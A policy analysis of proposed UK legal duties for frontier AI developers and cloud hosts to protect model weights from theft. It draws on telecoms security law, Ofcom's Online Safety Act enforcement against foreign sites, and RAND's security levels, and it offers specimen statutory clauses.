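American legislators have mostly avoided putting duties on the companies that supply computing power. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act bind developers only, while an earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which never became law, would also have bound those suppliers. Under the telecoms approach, a host would have only the duties in its contract with the developer. A small developer may have little power to dictate terms to a very large cloud company, so a direct duty on hosts seems justified. But a host often cannot tell what its customers' files contain,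 so the duty should start only when somebody tells it.

### Four firms under each test

Take four invented companies, and leave aside for now whether any of them keeps its models abroad.

- Aldgate is a giant with a turnover of £40 billion, and trained its best model with 3×10^26 operations.
- Birchwood, a start-up, has raised £2 billion from investors and sold nothing. It trained a model about as capable as Aldgate's with 6×10^25 operations.
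- Corvane is a cloud host with a turnover of £5 billion. It has trained no models, but it stores Birchwood's weights.
- Dunmore turns over £20 million and publishes its weights for anyone to download. It trained its model with 8×10^24 operations, partly on the answers of a rival's model, and testers found that the result could break into well-defended computers.

| Test | Aldgate | Birchwood | Corvane | Dunmore |
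| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turnover above £50 million | Bound | Escapes | Bound only if hosting counts as relevant activity | Escapes |
| Compute above 10^26 (California) | Bound | Escapes | Escapes | Escapes |
| Compute above 10^25 (EU) | Bound | Bound | Escapes | Escapes |
| Listed dangerous capability | Bound | Bound, once tested | Escapes | Bound, once tested |
| Possession of a dangerous model's weights | Bound | Bound | Bound | Bound, with everyone who downloads the model |

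Birchwood is the most worrying case because its weights are worth stealing, yet it has no revenue and meets neither part of California's definition. Even if it had used four times as much compute, 2.4×10^26 operations, it would have had only the lighter duties of a frontier developer until its revenue passed $500 million.

Dunmore is the hardest company for a regulator to find, because neither its size nor its training run would draw attention. A test based on who possesses the model would cover Dunmore, but it would also bind every hobbyist with a copy.

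No single test is good enough. The clause below combines three of them, and fills the gap that the earlier specimen left.

The proposed security duties would cover a model from the day its developer decides to train it with more than 10^25 operations, counting all later training. The Secretary of State could change this threshold by regulations. The regulator could exempt a model above the threshold if tests find none of the dangerous capabilities listed in regulations, and could designate any other model as covered if tests find one. A developer whose own tests find a listed capability in such a model would have to tell the regulator at once. Anyone who stores or runs a covered model's weights for a developer would have the same duty to protect them as the developer, from the day they learn that the model is covered.

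The lower compute threshold will cover some harmless models, which subsection (3) is meant to exempt. Covering a harmless model does less damage than missing a dangerous one, because theft cannot be undone. Subsection (2) is weaker than it looks, since a company that never tests its model has nothing to report.

Subsection (5) departs from California's practice. An early version of SB 53 let the state's Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer, but legislators replaced that power with annual recommendations to the legislature. The European Commission, by contrast, can change the EU threshold without a new Act. Being able to change the threshold quickly matters more here than it did for telecoms turnover, but a minister who could lower it alone could suddenly bind a whole industry, so Parliament could reasonably insist on a vote in both Houses.

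### Weights already published

Anyone can lawfully download Dunmore's model, so a duty to prevent copying it no longer serves a purpose. A security duty would still apply in full before a model is published, which matters because a developer may test a finished model and decide not to release it. It would also cover whatever the company holds back, such as its training methods, its next model, or a version it has not yet trained to refuse harmful requests. And it would require Dunmore to protect the official copy against tampering. An attacker who replaced the file on the download page with an altered one could affect everyone who downloads it afterwards, so Dunmore should publish a digital signature that lets people check what they received.

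The safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU AI Act, takes a similar approach. Developers who sign the Code commit to protecting a model's weights until they publish or securely delete them. The Code exempts any model less capable than one whose weights are already public, because a thief would gain little by stealing it. A British regulator could use the same test to decide which older models to release from the duty, but it would have to compare models ability by ability, because a model that is weaker overall may still be better at the one an attacker wants.

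## Reaching developers that keep their models abroad

A security duty has little effect if the company holding the model weights can ignore it. This was hardly a problem in telecoms, because an operator's masts, cables and customers are in the UK, and its licences to use radio spectrum have no value anywhere else. An operator could escape the Act only by selling or abandoning its network.

Most leading AI developers are American. They can keep their weights and senior staff in the United States and sell to British customers over the internet. Parliament can make rules about what a company does in California, but British officials cannot enter a building there or seize property without American consent. A duty could therefore bind a foreign developer in law even if the regulator could not check whether it complied.

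British courts also presume that an Act does not apply abroad unless Parliament has made that clear. In 2021 the Supreme Court applied this presumption against the Serious Fraud Office, which had handed a demand for documents to an officer of the American engineering company KBR at a meeting in London. The court held that the Office could not use its statutory power to demand documents the American parent held overseas, even though KBR had a British subsidiary. An AI law should therefore state that its duties and information powers cover foreign developers and the records they keep abroad.

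### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind falls between the two cases. Its headquarters and many of its senior researchers are in London, but its parent company, Alphabet, is American, and Google could keep the Gemini weights in data centres in any of several countries. A British regulator could visit the London offices, demand documents the British company controls, and interview people who help decide how Google protects the weights, but it could not inspect an American data centre.

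DeepMind has also cooperated voluntarily by letting the AI Security Institute test Gemini 3 before release. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that when a parliamentarian asked in January whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same for their latest models, Narayan declined to give a "running commentary".

A duty that applied only to companies based in Britain would put the whole burden on DeepMind, the leading developer with the strongest ties to the country, and give Google a reason to move sensitive work to California. The duty should depend on a connection to Britain that DeepMind's American competitors also have.

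### Five possible connections to Britain

If a developer has a UK subsidiary, the regulator could inspect the subsidiary's offices and records and fine it for its own failings. But English law treats a parent and its subsidiary as separate companies, and staff at a London sales office may know nothing about how the parent protects the model weights. Parliament would therefore have to put the security duty on the parent. If the parent were fined, a court could take its shares in the subsidiary, which are property in Britain, to pay the fine.

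Under the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires websites and apps to protect their users from illegal and harmful material, Ofcom can require a company to name a senior manager responsible for answering a demand for information. That manager can commit an offence if the company fails to answer properly. An AI regulator could have the same power, although a developer might name a manager based outside the UK.

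A thief could steal model weights stored in Oregon through an engineer in London who has permission to copy them. A British regulator could order the developer to put controls on that permission, which would help protect weights that never enter the UK. If the developer responded by withdrawing the permission, that would also close the route, but it would somewhat hinder the developer's London research.

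**UK data centres.** A developer may run its models in Britain to give customers faster answers or to keep customers' data in the country. The computers that run a model need its weights, so a thief who got into one British site could copy all of them. The regulator could inspect the site and order the developer or its host to improve security or remove the weights.

However, Britain has few places where a developer could train a leading model. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reports that Narayan told an audience at the Labour Party conference that the country lacked the infrastructure to build "superintelligence", AI that would surpass human abilities. Claims that depend on where training took place can also be hard to prove. Breese reports that Getty Images sued Stability AI for copying its pictures to train an image generator, but dropped that part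 of the case because there was no evidence that the training had happened in the UK.

Tying the duty to sales to UK users covers every developer that wants British revenue, wherever it is based. The Online Safety Act works similarly. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that the Act has no "country of origin" rule, so it applies to many American services with no physical presence in Britain. An AI regulator could demand information and order improvements, and a court could ultimately stop the sales. The duty should cover all of a seller's dangerous models, released or not.

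The UK could require developers abroad to appoint a UK representative. The EU AI Act already requires most developers of general-purpose models outside the EU to appoint a representative there, who keeps technical documents and gives them to the regulator on request. A UK representative could accept legal papers in London. American websites have argued that Ofcom failed to serve documents properly under a treaty between the UK and the US, and this would remove that argument.

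A representative is not necessarily liable for what the developer does, though. In 2021 the High Court held that people could not sue a representative appointed under data protection law for the foreign company's breaches. A full set of security plans in the representative's office would also be very useful to a spy, so the law should require only a summary there, with secure access to the rest.

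The following clause uses these connections together:

> **Developers outside the United Kingdom**
>
> (1) The duties in this Act apply to a frontier AI developer established in any country if it has a place of business in the United Kingdom, stores or runs a covered model there, or supplies one to people there.
>
> (2) Where the duties apply, they apply to all the developer's covered models, including those it keeps outside the United Kingdom and those it has not released.
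>
> (3) A developer with no place of business in the United Kingdom must appoint a representative there who can accept legal documents and produce the records that regulations specify.
>
> (4) The regulator may accept an assessment by a foreign public body, or by an auditor the regulator has approved, as evidence about systems outside the United Kingdom.

### Ofcom's record against American websites

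The best test of a duty based on sales or use is Ofcom's enforcement of the Online Safety Act, which has mostly been against companies with no UK property. Griffiths (2026), Ofcom's group director for online safety, told a House of Lords committee in the letter *Online Safety Act* on 6 October that Ofcom had imposed 31 fines totalling over £7 million on 11 providers. Two providers had paid a total of £135,000, less than 2% of the amount imposed.

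Two weeks later, Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told MPs that four of the other sites had "geo-blocked" the UK, meaning that they turned British visitors away, and that three were still running unchanged, according to a news report quoted in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026).

The American discussion board 4chan has resisted Ofcom most openly. Ofcom fined it £20,000 in October 2025 for failing to supply information and a further £520,000 in March 2026, mostly for having no age checks on pornography. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels* reports that 4chan's lawyer, Preston Byrne, answered Ofcom's renewed demand for the money with an AI-generated hamster.

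In August 2025, 4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, had asked a federal judge in Washington to declare the Online Safety Act unenforceable against them and to bar Ofcom from applying it. *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* (Curcio, 2026) reports that Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the case on 15 September 2026 because Ofcom is part of a foreign state, and American law generally protects foreign states from being sued. He wrote that the forums had tried to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield".

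Contreras did not decide whether Ofcom could collect its fines in America. Byrne (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, quotes him as saying that American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution, and need not enforce foreign penalties at all. Dawes told MPs that if foreign courts got in the way, Ofcom would at some point have to accept that "we won't be able to recover that money".

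An AI developer would find the constitutional argument harder to make, because a duty to guard weights does not restrict what anyone may publish. It might still argue, as 4chan did, that demands for its records were an unreasonable search. The point about penalties would apply to an AI regulator's fines as it does to Ofcom's.

Ofcom's record is better if judged by whether platforms changed their conduct instead of whether they paid their fines. By the time Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £730,000 in September, the site had brought in age checks. Byrne, who is campaigning against Ofcom, says the regulator has sent orders to about 200 American platforms and that only four refused, all of them Byrne's clients. So few refusals are weak evidence that Ofcom has been defeated, as Byrne claims, although a platform that did not refuse may still have done very little.

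Large companies behave differently. Meta, TikTok and X went to the High Court in London to challenge Ofcom's demands for data on harmful content, but on 30 October the court refused them permission to proceed (Ward-Brennan, 2026, *Meta and Tiktok lose High Court battle against Ofcom's regulatory data demands*). Griffiths expects larger firms to be more likely to pay, and to have UK assets that Ofcom can pursue if they do not. OpenAI and Anthropic have London offices and many British business customers, so they resemble Meta far more than 4chan. A small foreign laboratory with a dangerous model and no British office would be closer to 4chan.

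Ofcom's last resort is a court order that blocks a site in the UK or cuts off its British income. Griffiths explains that Ofcom cannot get one merely because a company has not paid, and has suggested that Parliament change this. Extending that power to AI would do less good. A pornography site that geo-blocks Britain no longer exposes British children to its content, so the law has achieved its purpose. An AI developer that leaves the British market still has the same weights on the same computers, and a foreign intelligence service can steal them as easily as before. The government accepted similar reasoning in September 2026 when it rejected an emergency "kill switch" for AI. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) relays the government's view that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if it remained available elsewhere. Blocking would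 protect the weights only if the threat of it persuaded a developer to improve its security and stay.

### Would Britain lose access to the best models?

On the BBC on 6 December 2026, Reynolds focused on the opposite threat, that a British law might lead developers to withhold their models. That "would be counterproductive", according to Faisal (2026) in *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*. Reynolds said no single country could legislate for the problem, because the most advanced models come first from the United States and then, after a delay, from China. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, quotes him as saying that it was "not as easy" as passing a law. The government would rather seek common international safeguards, and Business Quarter reports that it plans to propose a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027.

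Britain would also be less safe if its defenders lost access to foreign AI tools while attackers kept them. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, which criticises an October amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, gives the example of somebody using OpenAI's tools to find a flaw in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate 70% of websites use.

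The best evidence on how often countries lose access to AI models because of regulation is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 7% of these releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases they recorded to regulation. John Lidiard, one of the researchers, told Euronews (2026) that policymakers should take delays into account when they design AI rules.

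Reynolds is right that developers sometimes hold models back because of regulation, but the same study gives several reasons to doubt that a security duty would have this effect. Most of the regulatory cases involved data protection law, especially as applied to training on personal data, and a duty to guard weights would not create that difficulty. Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest at the time. The study also found no strong evidence that the EU AI Act had caused any delay, although the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied only in the last ten months of the study period, when the Commission could not yet enforce them.

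Developers' response to those rules is also fairly encouraging. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in 2025, including its commitments on protecting weights. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains those commitments. Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainty, and also had the highest rate of delayed and withheld releases in GovAI's data, about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK, so companies differ in how much regulation they will accept.

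Most leading developers have already promised the UK something similar. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, they agreed to voluntary commitments that included investing in security to protect unreleased weights. Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* argues that these commitments could largely supply the safety rules Britain needs. A company would find it awkward to leave the country over a law that required it to do what it had already promised.

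A developer's choice also depends on what other countries require. The measure in the earlier example costs £40 million a year. A developer that makes £300 million a year in profit from British customers would rather pay for it than leave, while one that makes £20 million would rather leave. If the EU or California required the same measure, neither would save anything by leaving Britain. The risk of losing access is therefore greatest where British rules go well beyond everyone else's. The EU can go further than Britain with less risk because its market is larger. The think tank CEPS (2026) describes "the gravitational pull of the world's largest regulatory market" as a source of European influence over developers.

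Avoiding legislation has not guaranteed access either. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that the AI Security Institute had not been able to test Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before its release. Dacombe (2026) writes in *Britain can’t ban its way to AI power* that the institute had always depended on the goodwill of American companies and, officials now suspect, of the American government. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only days earlier, so the Mythos case may have been an isolated decision. But it weakens the idea that Britain can secure cooperation without compulsion.

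The day before the BBC interview, the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, had publicly taken a different position from Reynolds. She called for independent testing before release to become an established requirement, as it is for aircraft and medicines. She said that "Released models cannot be recalled" (Constantin, 2026, *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*), and the same reasoning applies to stolen models.

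### What would remain if Washington objected

The American government might well object to a British duty. CSIS notes that the government has opposed American states' attempts to regulate frontier AI, and it is unlikely to be more tolerant of a foreign parliament. Members of Congress have also introduced two bills, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act, which Byrne says would let Americans sue foreign "censors" in federal court. The bills target online speech, but a British drafter should check whether their final wording could cover an AI regulator, because the immunity that protected Ofcom in the 4chan case might not be available.

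The US government can also cut off access itself. GovAI found that American export controls had led Anthropic to withdraw both its widely available Fable model and the version of Mythos it offered to selected organisations. It suggests that American national security concerns may now be a bigger obstacle to European access than regulation.

On security, though, the British and American governments want much the same thing. American agencies have accused Chinese companies of copying American models, and they have good reason to want the weights protected. If they object, it will probably be to British officials collecting detailed evidence about weaknesses at American companies.

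If the US government told developers not to cooperate, a British regulator could still enforce the duty at their UK offices, at British data centres that hold weights, and on any remote access that staff in Britain have to systems abroad. It could also supervise much of DeepMind's work. Public bodies could refuse to buy from developers that gave no evidence of their security, which would require no legal power overseas. None of this would make a data centre in Texas more secure, so a capable attacker would target it instead.

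Britain would need American help to reach developers that keep their models in the United States. The most promising provision for this is subsection (4) of the specimen clause. If CAISI, the American counterpart to the AI Security Institute, or another American agency assessed a developer's defences, the British regulator could accept the result without seeing the underlying evidence. Otherwise, the developer could hire an auditor acceptable to both governments, who would examine the systems in the United States and send the regulator only the conclusions. The regulator would be relying on someone else's judgement, so it should at least see the standard the auditor applied and know which systems the audit left out.

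## Turning the duty into a code of practice

Engineers need more detail than a requirement that security measures be "appropriate and proportionate". Ministers supply it in the Code, which even covers who may log in to a router and from which computer. An AI law would need a similar document, and the telecoms Code is good evidence of how much force such guidance can have and how long ministers take to change it.

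### The legal force of guidance

Departing from the Code is not in itself a breach, but section 105H requires courts and Ofcom to take into account any Code provision that is relevant and was in force at the time in question. Ofcom must do this when it assesses a company, enforces the security duties or orders interim steps. A court examining in 2028 what a company did in 2025 would therefore use the 2025 text, even if ministers had since revised it.

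Under section 105I, Ofcom can make a company explain a departure from the code only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect one. Ofcom must tell the company which provision it has in mind and how the company appears to be departing from it. The company then has a legal duty to admit or deny the departure, with reasons, within the time Ofcom sets.

If several engineers at an operator share one administrator account when the Code calls for separate ones, Ofcom cannot fine the operator for that alone. If the operator explains that the account works only in a guarded room where staff sign a log, Ofcom may accept that it has met its duty another way. If the only reason is convenience, the shared account is evidence that the operator failed to take appropriate measures, and Ofcom can fine it for that failure.

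Some departures from the code are harder to justify than others, depending on the verb used in the measure. The current edition, DSIT's *Telecommunications Security Code of Practice* (2026), defines three. "Shall" marks a measure that officials think has only one workable technical solution, "should" marks the best solution in most cases, and "may" means that a company probably has several good options. Most of the measures use "shall".

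A company that follows the whole Code has strong evidence of compliance but no guaranteed defence, because section 105H does not create one. The NCSC will not tell a company whether its measures satisfy the law, and it will not report the company to Ofcom if they do not.

An AI law should copy most of this. Developers' systems differ, and some technical instructions will be wrong for some of them, so a company needs a lawful way to depart from the code. But Ofcom asks for reasons only after it suspects a departure. With AI, that could be too late if the departure has already let somebody copy a model's weights. An AI developer should therefore have to explain any planned departure from the most important measures before it starts training.

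### What the measures require

The first edition had 258 measures, due between 31 March 2024 and 31 March 2028. Officials generally gave the most important and the simplest measures the earliest deadlines.

Many of the Code's measures protect the "management plane", the part of a network through which engineers configure everything else. An intruder who controls it can do almost anything to the network and may stay hidden for years. The Code therefore gave companies until 31 March 2025 to provide each administrator with a personal account. By 31 March 2027, they should grant powerful permissions only for a limited time and a recorded task, and the permissions should end automatically with the task. Administrators should also work from dedicated computers with no direct access to email, a common route for attackers. Companies can keep an emergency account for when the normal system fails,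 but using it should set off an alert. An AI developer could apply nearly all of this to the people who can copy its model weights.

Other measures concern buying equipment. Before awarding a contract, a provider should make sure that somebody has tested the equipment's security functions and fed it malformed data to see whether it fails. The provider can rely on an outside test only if it is repeatable, independent of the supplier and relevant to the exact product and settings. Ofcom found that more than half of Tier 1 providers seemed to regard meaningful testing before a contract as uneconomic or impractical. Most of them do some testing after signing, and Ofcom is considering whether a test before the equipment goes live would be enough. An AI code could avoid this difficulty by forbidding anyone to connect untested equipment to systems holding model weights, while letting the company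 decide when to test.

The Code also has a principle of "assumed compromise". Providers should normally assume that skilled attackers have already got into the systems that control the rest of the network, and should be rebuilding those systems from clean software every 24 months by March 2027. This is a sensible defence against pre-positioning, in which an attacker gains a hidden foothold to do harm later. It does much less against theft, because an intruder who wants model weights only has to stay long enough to copy them.

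### What the Code costs

The government's latest cost figures cover only the changes it made in 2026. DSIT's *Explanatory memorandum to the revised Telecommunications Security Code of Practice 2026* (2026) estimates that each provider would pay a one-off £1.9 million to £3.2 million, then about £285,000 to £445,000 a year. If all 38 providers in the top two tiers paid those amounts, the total would be £72 million to £122 million at first and £11 million to £17 million a year afterwards.

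DSIT calls these costs "minor" relative to the sector's revenues. That is fair for a company with a turnover of £1 billion, which would spend about 0.2% to 0.3% of its annual turnover on the initial work. For a company at the £50 million turnover threshold for Tier 2, the same sum would be 4% to 6%. Smaller companies may well pay less than the estimate, since DSIT says costs vary with size, but it did not publish separate figures for them.

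The industry's own estimates varied much more. Officials sent the large and medium-sized providers a cost survey and got seven replies. Drawing on the survey and the consultation, the UK government reports that most providers expected modest or moderate costs and a few gave figures many times higher, but it does not publish the amounts. Providers said that more time would significantly lower their costs, and that even modest guidance becomes expensive to apply across an extensive network.

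These figures are a poor guide to what an AI code would cost. A developer keeps its weights in far fewer places than an operator keeps network equipment, but it has to protect them against the most capable intelligence services.

### How ministers revised the Code

Ministers must consult on every revision as well as on the first edition, and Parliament then has its 40 days to block the text. This period excludes any time when Parliament is dissolved or prorogued, or when both Houses are adjourned for more than four days, so the wait can be much longer than 40 calendar days. SCL's *New telecoms security regulations and an accompanying draft code of practice laid* (2022) shows that the first draft was before Parliament by 6 September 2022, but ministers did not issue it until 1 December, after the break for the party conferences.

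No law sets how often ministers must review the Code. In January 2025, the UK government (2025) published Ofcom's view that no new threat or technology justified an update. Seven months later it proposed one, citing advice from the NCSC and recent attacks on American telecoms networks that were linked to a hostile state. Ofcom had based its view on the first round of compliance monitoring, which is a good way to learn what companies are doing but reveals little about attackers. An AI law should require a review at least once a year and give the technical agency a formal role in it.

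The consultation ran from 28 August to 22 October 2025 and drew 30 responses, from operators such as BT and VodafoneThree and suppliers such as Ericsson and Amazon Web Services. The most unpopular proposal was that operators should restart their equipment at least monthly. Some malicious software exists only in a machine's working memory, so a restart removes it. Operators replied that restarting so much equipment so often could cause the loss of service that the Code is meant to prevent. The government replaced the monthly interval with guidance to restart equipment periodically during routine updates, giving priority to the equipment most at risk.

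techUK's *Telecoms security and resilience* lists other concessions. Ministers dropped a measure on detecting intruders in signalling, the messages that networks exchange to set up and route calls. They also relaxed a fortnightly check that techUK considered disproportionate, although the government knew that some providers already did it weekly. techUK had asked for no new deadlines before 31 March 2030. It did not get that, but ministers moved many of the new measures to December 2029.

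Consultation made it easier to weaken the draft code than to strengthen it. Respondents suggested tougher or more detailed guidance on automation, checking that security logs work, and internet-facing connections between programs. The government rejected these suggestions, saying it would not be appropriate to add to the burden after consulting. Officials writing an AI code should therefore consult on the strictest version they might want.

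Ministers also wanted to extend the rule against default passwords to test networks, citing a 2024 breach at Microsoft in which the attackers got in through an old test system. Providers objected to new work under a deadline that had already passed, so the government made it a separate measure due in March 2028, about four years after the attack that prompted it. Until then the general duty still applies, and a company whose neglected test system let an attacker into its live network could be in breach of that duty.

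DSIT laid the revised draft on 3 June 2026. The 40 days ended on 12 July, and DSIT issued the new edition on 14 July. A code takes effect on publication unless it names another date, so the revised Code has been in force since then. It has 281 measures, 24 of them new, and the last are due on 31 December 2029.

### Does monitoring turn the Code into a checklist?

Ministers want companies to consider their risks as a whole, but some respondents said that Ofcom's monitoring pushes them towards a "checklist" approach of working through the measures one by one. Ofcom collects information in batches that follow the Code's deadlines, covering 67 measures in the first two rounds and a further 64 in the third.

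The government replied that Ofcom uses this information to supervise companies and needs it for its annual report, in which the Act requires it to state how far providers have followed the Code. This explains why Ofcom asks but does not really answer the complaint. A company with a limited security budget may reasonably spend it on the measures Ofcom is about to ask about, even if its worst weakness is elsewhere.

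Detailed measures are still needed despite this complaint, because a regulator that asked only general questions would get general answers. An AI law could reduce the problem by requiring the regulator to report on the results of simulated attacks as well as on adherence to the code. A company that followed every measure but still lost a dummy set of model weights to the testers would then face questions about the failure.

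### The Code's dates beside one developer's models

The table sets the Code's dates beside a selection of the models that OpenAI released over the same period.

| Date | What happened, or will happen, under the Code | OpenAI releases since the previous row |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 December 2022 | First edition takes effect | ChatGPT (the day before) |
| 31 March 2024 | 46 measures due for Tier 1 | GPT-4 (March 2023), GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) |
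| 31 March 2025 | The same 46 due for Tier 2, and 31 more for both tiers | GPT-4o (May 2024), o1 (December 2024), GPT-4.5 (February 2025) |
| 28 August 2025 | Consultation on the revision opens | o3 (April 2025), GPT-5 (August 2025) |
| 14 July 2026 | Revised edition takes effect | GPT-5.1 (November 2025), GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and others |
| 31 March 2027 | 112 measures due, and 54 on suppliers due in all contracts | GPT-6 Astra (2026) and others |
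| 31 March 2028 | 26 measures due | |
| 31 December 2028 | 3 measures due | |
| 31 December 2029 | 9 measures due | |

On this timetable, OpenAI would have released GPT-4 a year before any measure was due, so none would have been required to protect the model from theft in 2023. The largest group of measures, including most of the controls on administrators, would not have been due until more than four years after the Code was issued.

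The revision was also slow, taking 320 days from the start of the consultation until the new edition took effect. OpenAI released at least two successors to GPT-5 in that time. The parliamentary stage took only 41 days, so removing it would save little time. The consultation lasted eight weeks, and officials then needed more than seven months to collect information on costs, settle the text and lay the draft before Parliament. Ministers could save much more by drafting faster, with staff who work on the code continuously.

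The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Code because many security measures do not depend on which model a company is protecting. Giving each administrator a personal account, for example, would have protected GPT-4 as well as it protects GPT-6 Astra. The table is a strong argument against long deadlines but a weaker one against having a code.

### What could stay the same and what could not

The revision of the telecoms code gives some idea of which parts last. After nearly three years, the government proposed changes to only 26 of the 258 original measures, and withdrew several of those. Jackson judged most of the changes "fairly small to modest". The new material mostly covered technology that had spread since 2022, such as network automation, or attacks that had become more common.

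An AI code could likewise keep its basic controls for years, because they do not depend on how a model works. These include limits on who can access the weights, a second person's approval for risky changes, records that an intruder cannot alter, a right to inspect suppliers, and rehearsals of the response to a theft.

The description of what needs protecting would change much sooner. When OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024, it hid the model's raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason. A code written a year earlier would probably not have listed that reasoning as something to protect. AI agents raise a similar problem. The revised telecoms Code gives providers until December 2029 to adopt its new measures on "service accounts", which are accounts used by programs rather than people. An AI developer whose agents write and run code on its own systems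 needs such controls from the first day.

Time limits for repairing software would also need frequent review. Operators have at most 14 days to fix an exposed flaw that attackers are already using. That may be too long once attackers have AI tools that can find flaws and write the code to exploit them.

References to outside standards can also go out of date. The Code reproduces parts of the Cyber Assessment Framework, the NCSC's general guide to judging an organisation's security. The NCSC updated the framework several times after 2022, but the Code kept the old extracts until July 2026. Some providers wanted a measure requiring them to review each year's changes. The government refused to link the Code to a "live" version, because ministers cannot change the Code without laying it before Parliament. An AI code that relied on a published security standard would go out of date in the same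 way, unless its governing Act allowed it to follow later editions.

The clause below would deal with these problems:

> **Codes of practice**
>
> (1) The Secretary of State may issue codes giving guidance on the duties in this Act, and must review each code at least every 12 months with the advice of the technical agency.
>
> (2) A code may refer to a document published by the technical agency as the agency revises it from time to time.
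>
> (3) If the Secretary of State considers a revision urgent, it takes effect on publication, but lapses after 40 days unless both Houses have approved it.
>
> (4) A code may set a deadline by reference to an event, including the start of training or the first use of a covered model.
>
> (5) A developer that intends to depart from a measure the code describes as essential must give the regulator its reasons before training a covered model.

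Subsection (2) would let the agency change what is expected of companies without a vote. That is easier to accept for guidance than for binding rules, because a company that disagrees with guidance can explain why, but the agency should still have to consult the developers. Subsection (3) carries a similar risk. Ministers used this procedure to make many of the Covid-19 restrictions, and parliamentary committees complained that they were using it when there was no real urgency.

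More frequent revision would also make it harder for a company to know which version applied on a given day. The telecoms Act already allows a code to include transitional provisions, and an AI code should use them to specify whether a developer halfway through a training run must switch to the new measures at once or may finish under the old ones.

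## What a code for AI developers could require

If ministers had the power to issue a code for AI developers, they could draw on material that several bodies have already published on protecting AI models. Much of it relies on RAND's scale of five security levels.

### RAND's security levels

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues introduced the scale in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report. They identified 38 distinct ways to attack a developer, according to a summary with the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-authored the report. They estimated which attackers could carry out each attack, from opportunistic criminals to the best-resourced state operations, and defined each level by the attackers it should keep out. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* gives short definitions, which the table paraphrases.

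| Level | What a developer at this level can stop |
| --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Most professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading "cyber-capable institutions" |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions |

The attackers at levels 4 and 5 are mainly the intelligence and military agencies of a few states, and the same agency could fall into either level depending on how badly it wants the model. The definition of SL5 is also weaker than the others, because it requires only that someone could "plausibly" claim the system would stop the attacker, whereas a system at levels 1 to 4 can "likely" do so. A regulator would find it very hard to prove that a company had failed to meet the SL5 definition.

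Nevo and colleagues also suggested preliminary benchmarks, which list measures for each level. A drafter can therefore adopt the goals, the lists, or both. Google DeepMind's safety framework adopts the goals but leaves out the concrete measures. It sets levels "generally aligned with" RAND's, a phrase that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises as vague. If British regulations set the goal, the code could list the measures, and the technical agency could update them as attackers improved.

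Two groups have extended RAND's scale since 2024. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) applied it to research methods, which the specimen duty also protects. They found 44 ways to steal these methods, some as simple as a brief conversation or a look at a screen. Their main recommendation was that companies divide the knowledge so that few people know a whole method. Their levels describe what it takes to protect a secret from a given attacker, but organisations must decide which secrets deserve that protection. RAND's original scale has the same limit, so ministers would have to decide which models need level 4.

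The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that began work in March 2025, is trying to turn the top level into a usable standard. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), describes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, who can spend years and up to $1 billion on an operation. Security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, but it notes that they do not necessarily endorse all of it. The draft builds on a US government catalogue of security controls and US rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, so the NCSC would have to supply British equivalents.

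### Text that ministers could borrow

The closest British text is the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025). The European standards body ETSI based its standard *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) on it. The EU's equivalent is the security part of its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. California's rules are in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53.

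| Text | Who it covers | Which attacker it assumes | Whether it binds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK government code and ETSI standard | Almost anyone who builds or runs an AI system; the UK code leaves out academics whose systems nobody will deploy | None in particular | No |
| European Commission chapter | Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models; its drafters expected 5 to 15 companies | Each company names its own, and must include insiders and non-state outsiders | Companies choose whether to sign, but the AI Act's duty to secure their models binds them anyway |
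| California Legislature, SB 53 | Large frontier developers | "Internal or external parties" | Yes, but each company writes its own security framework |

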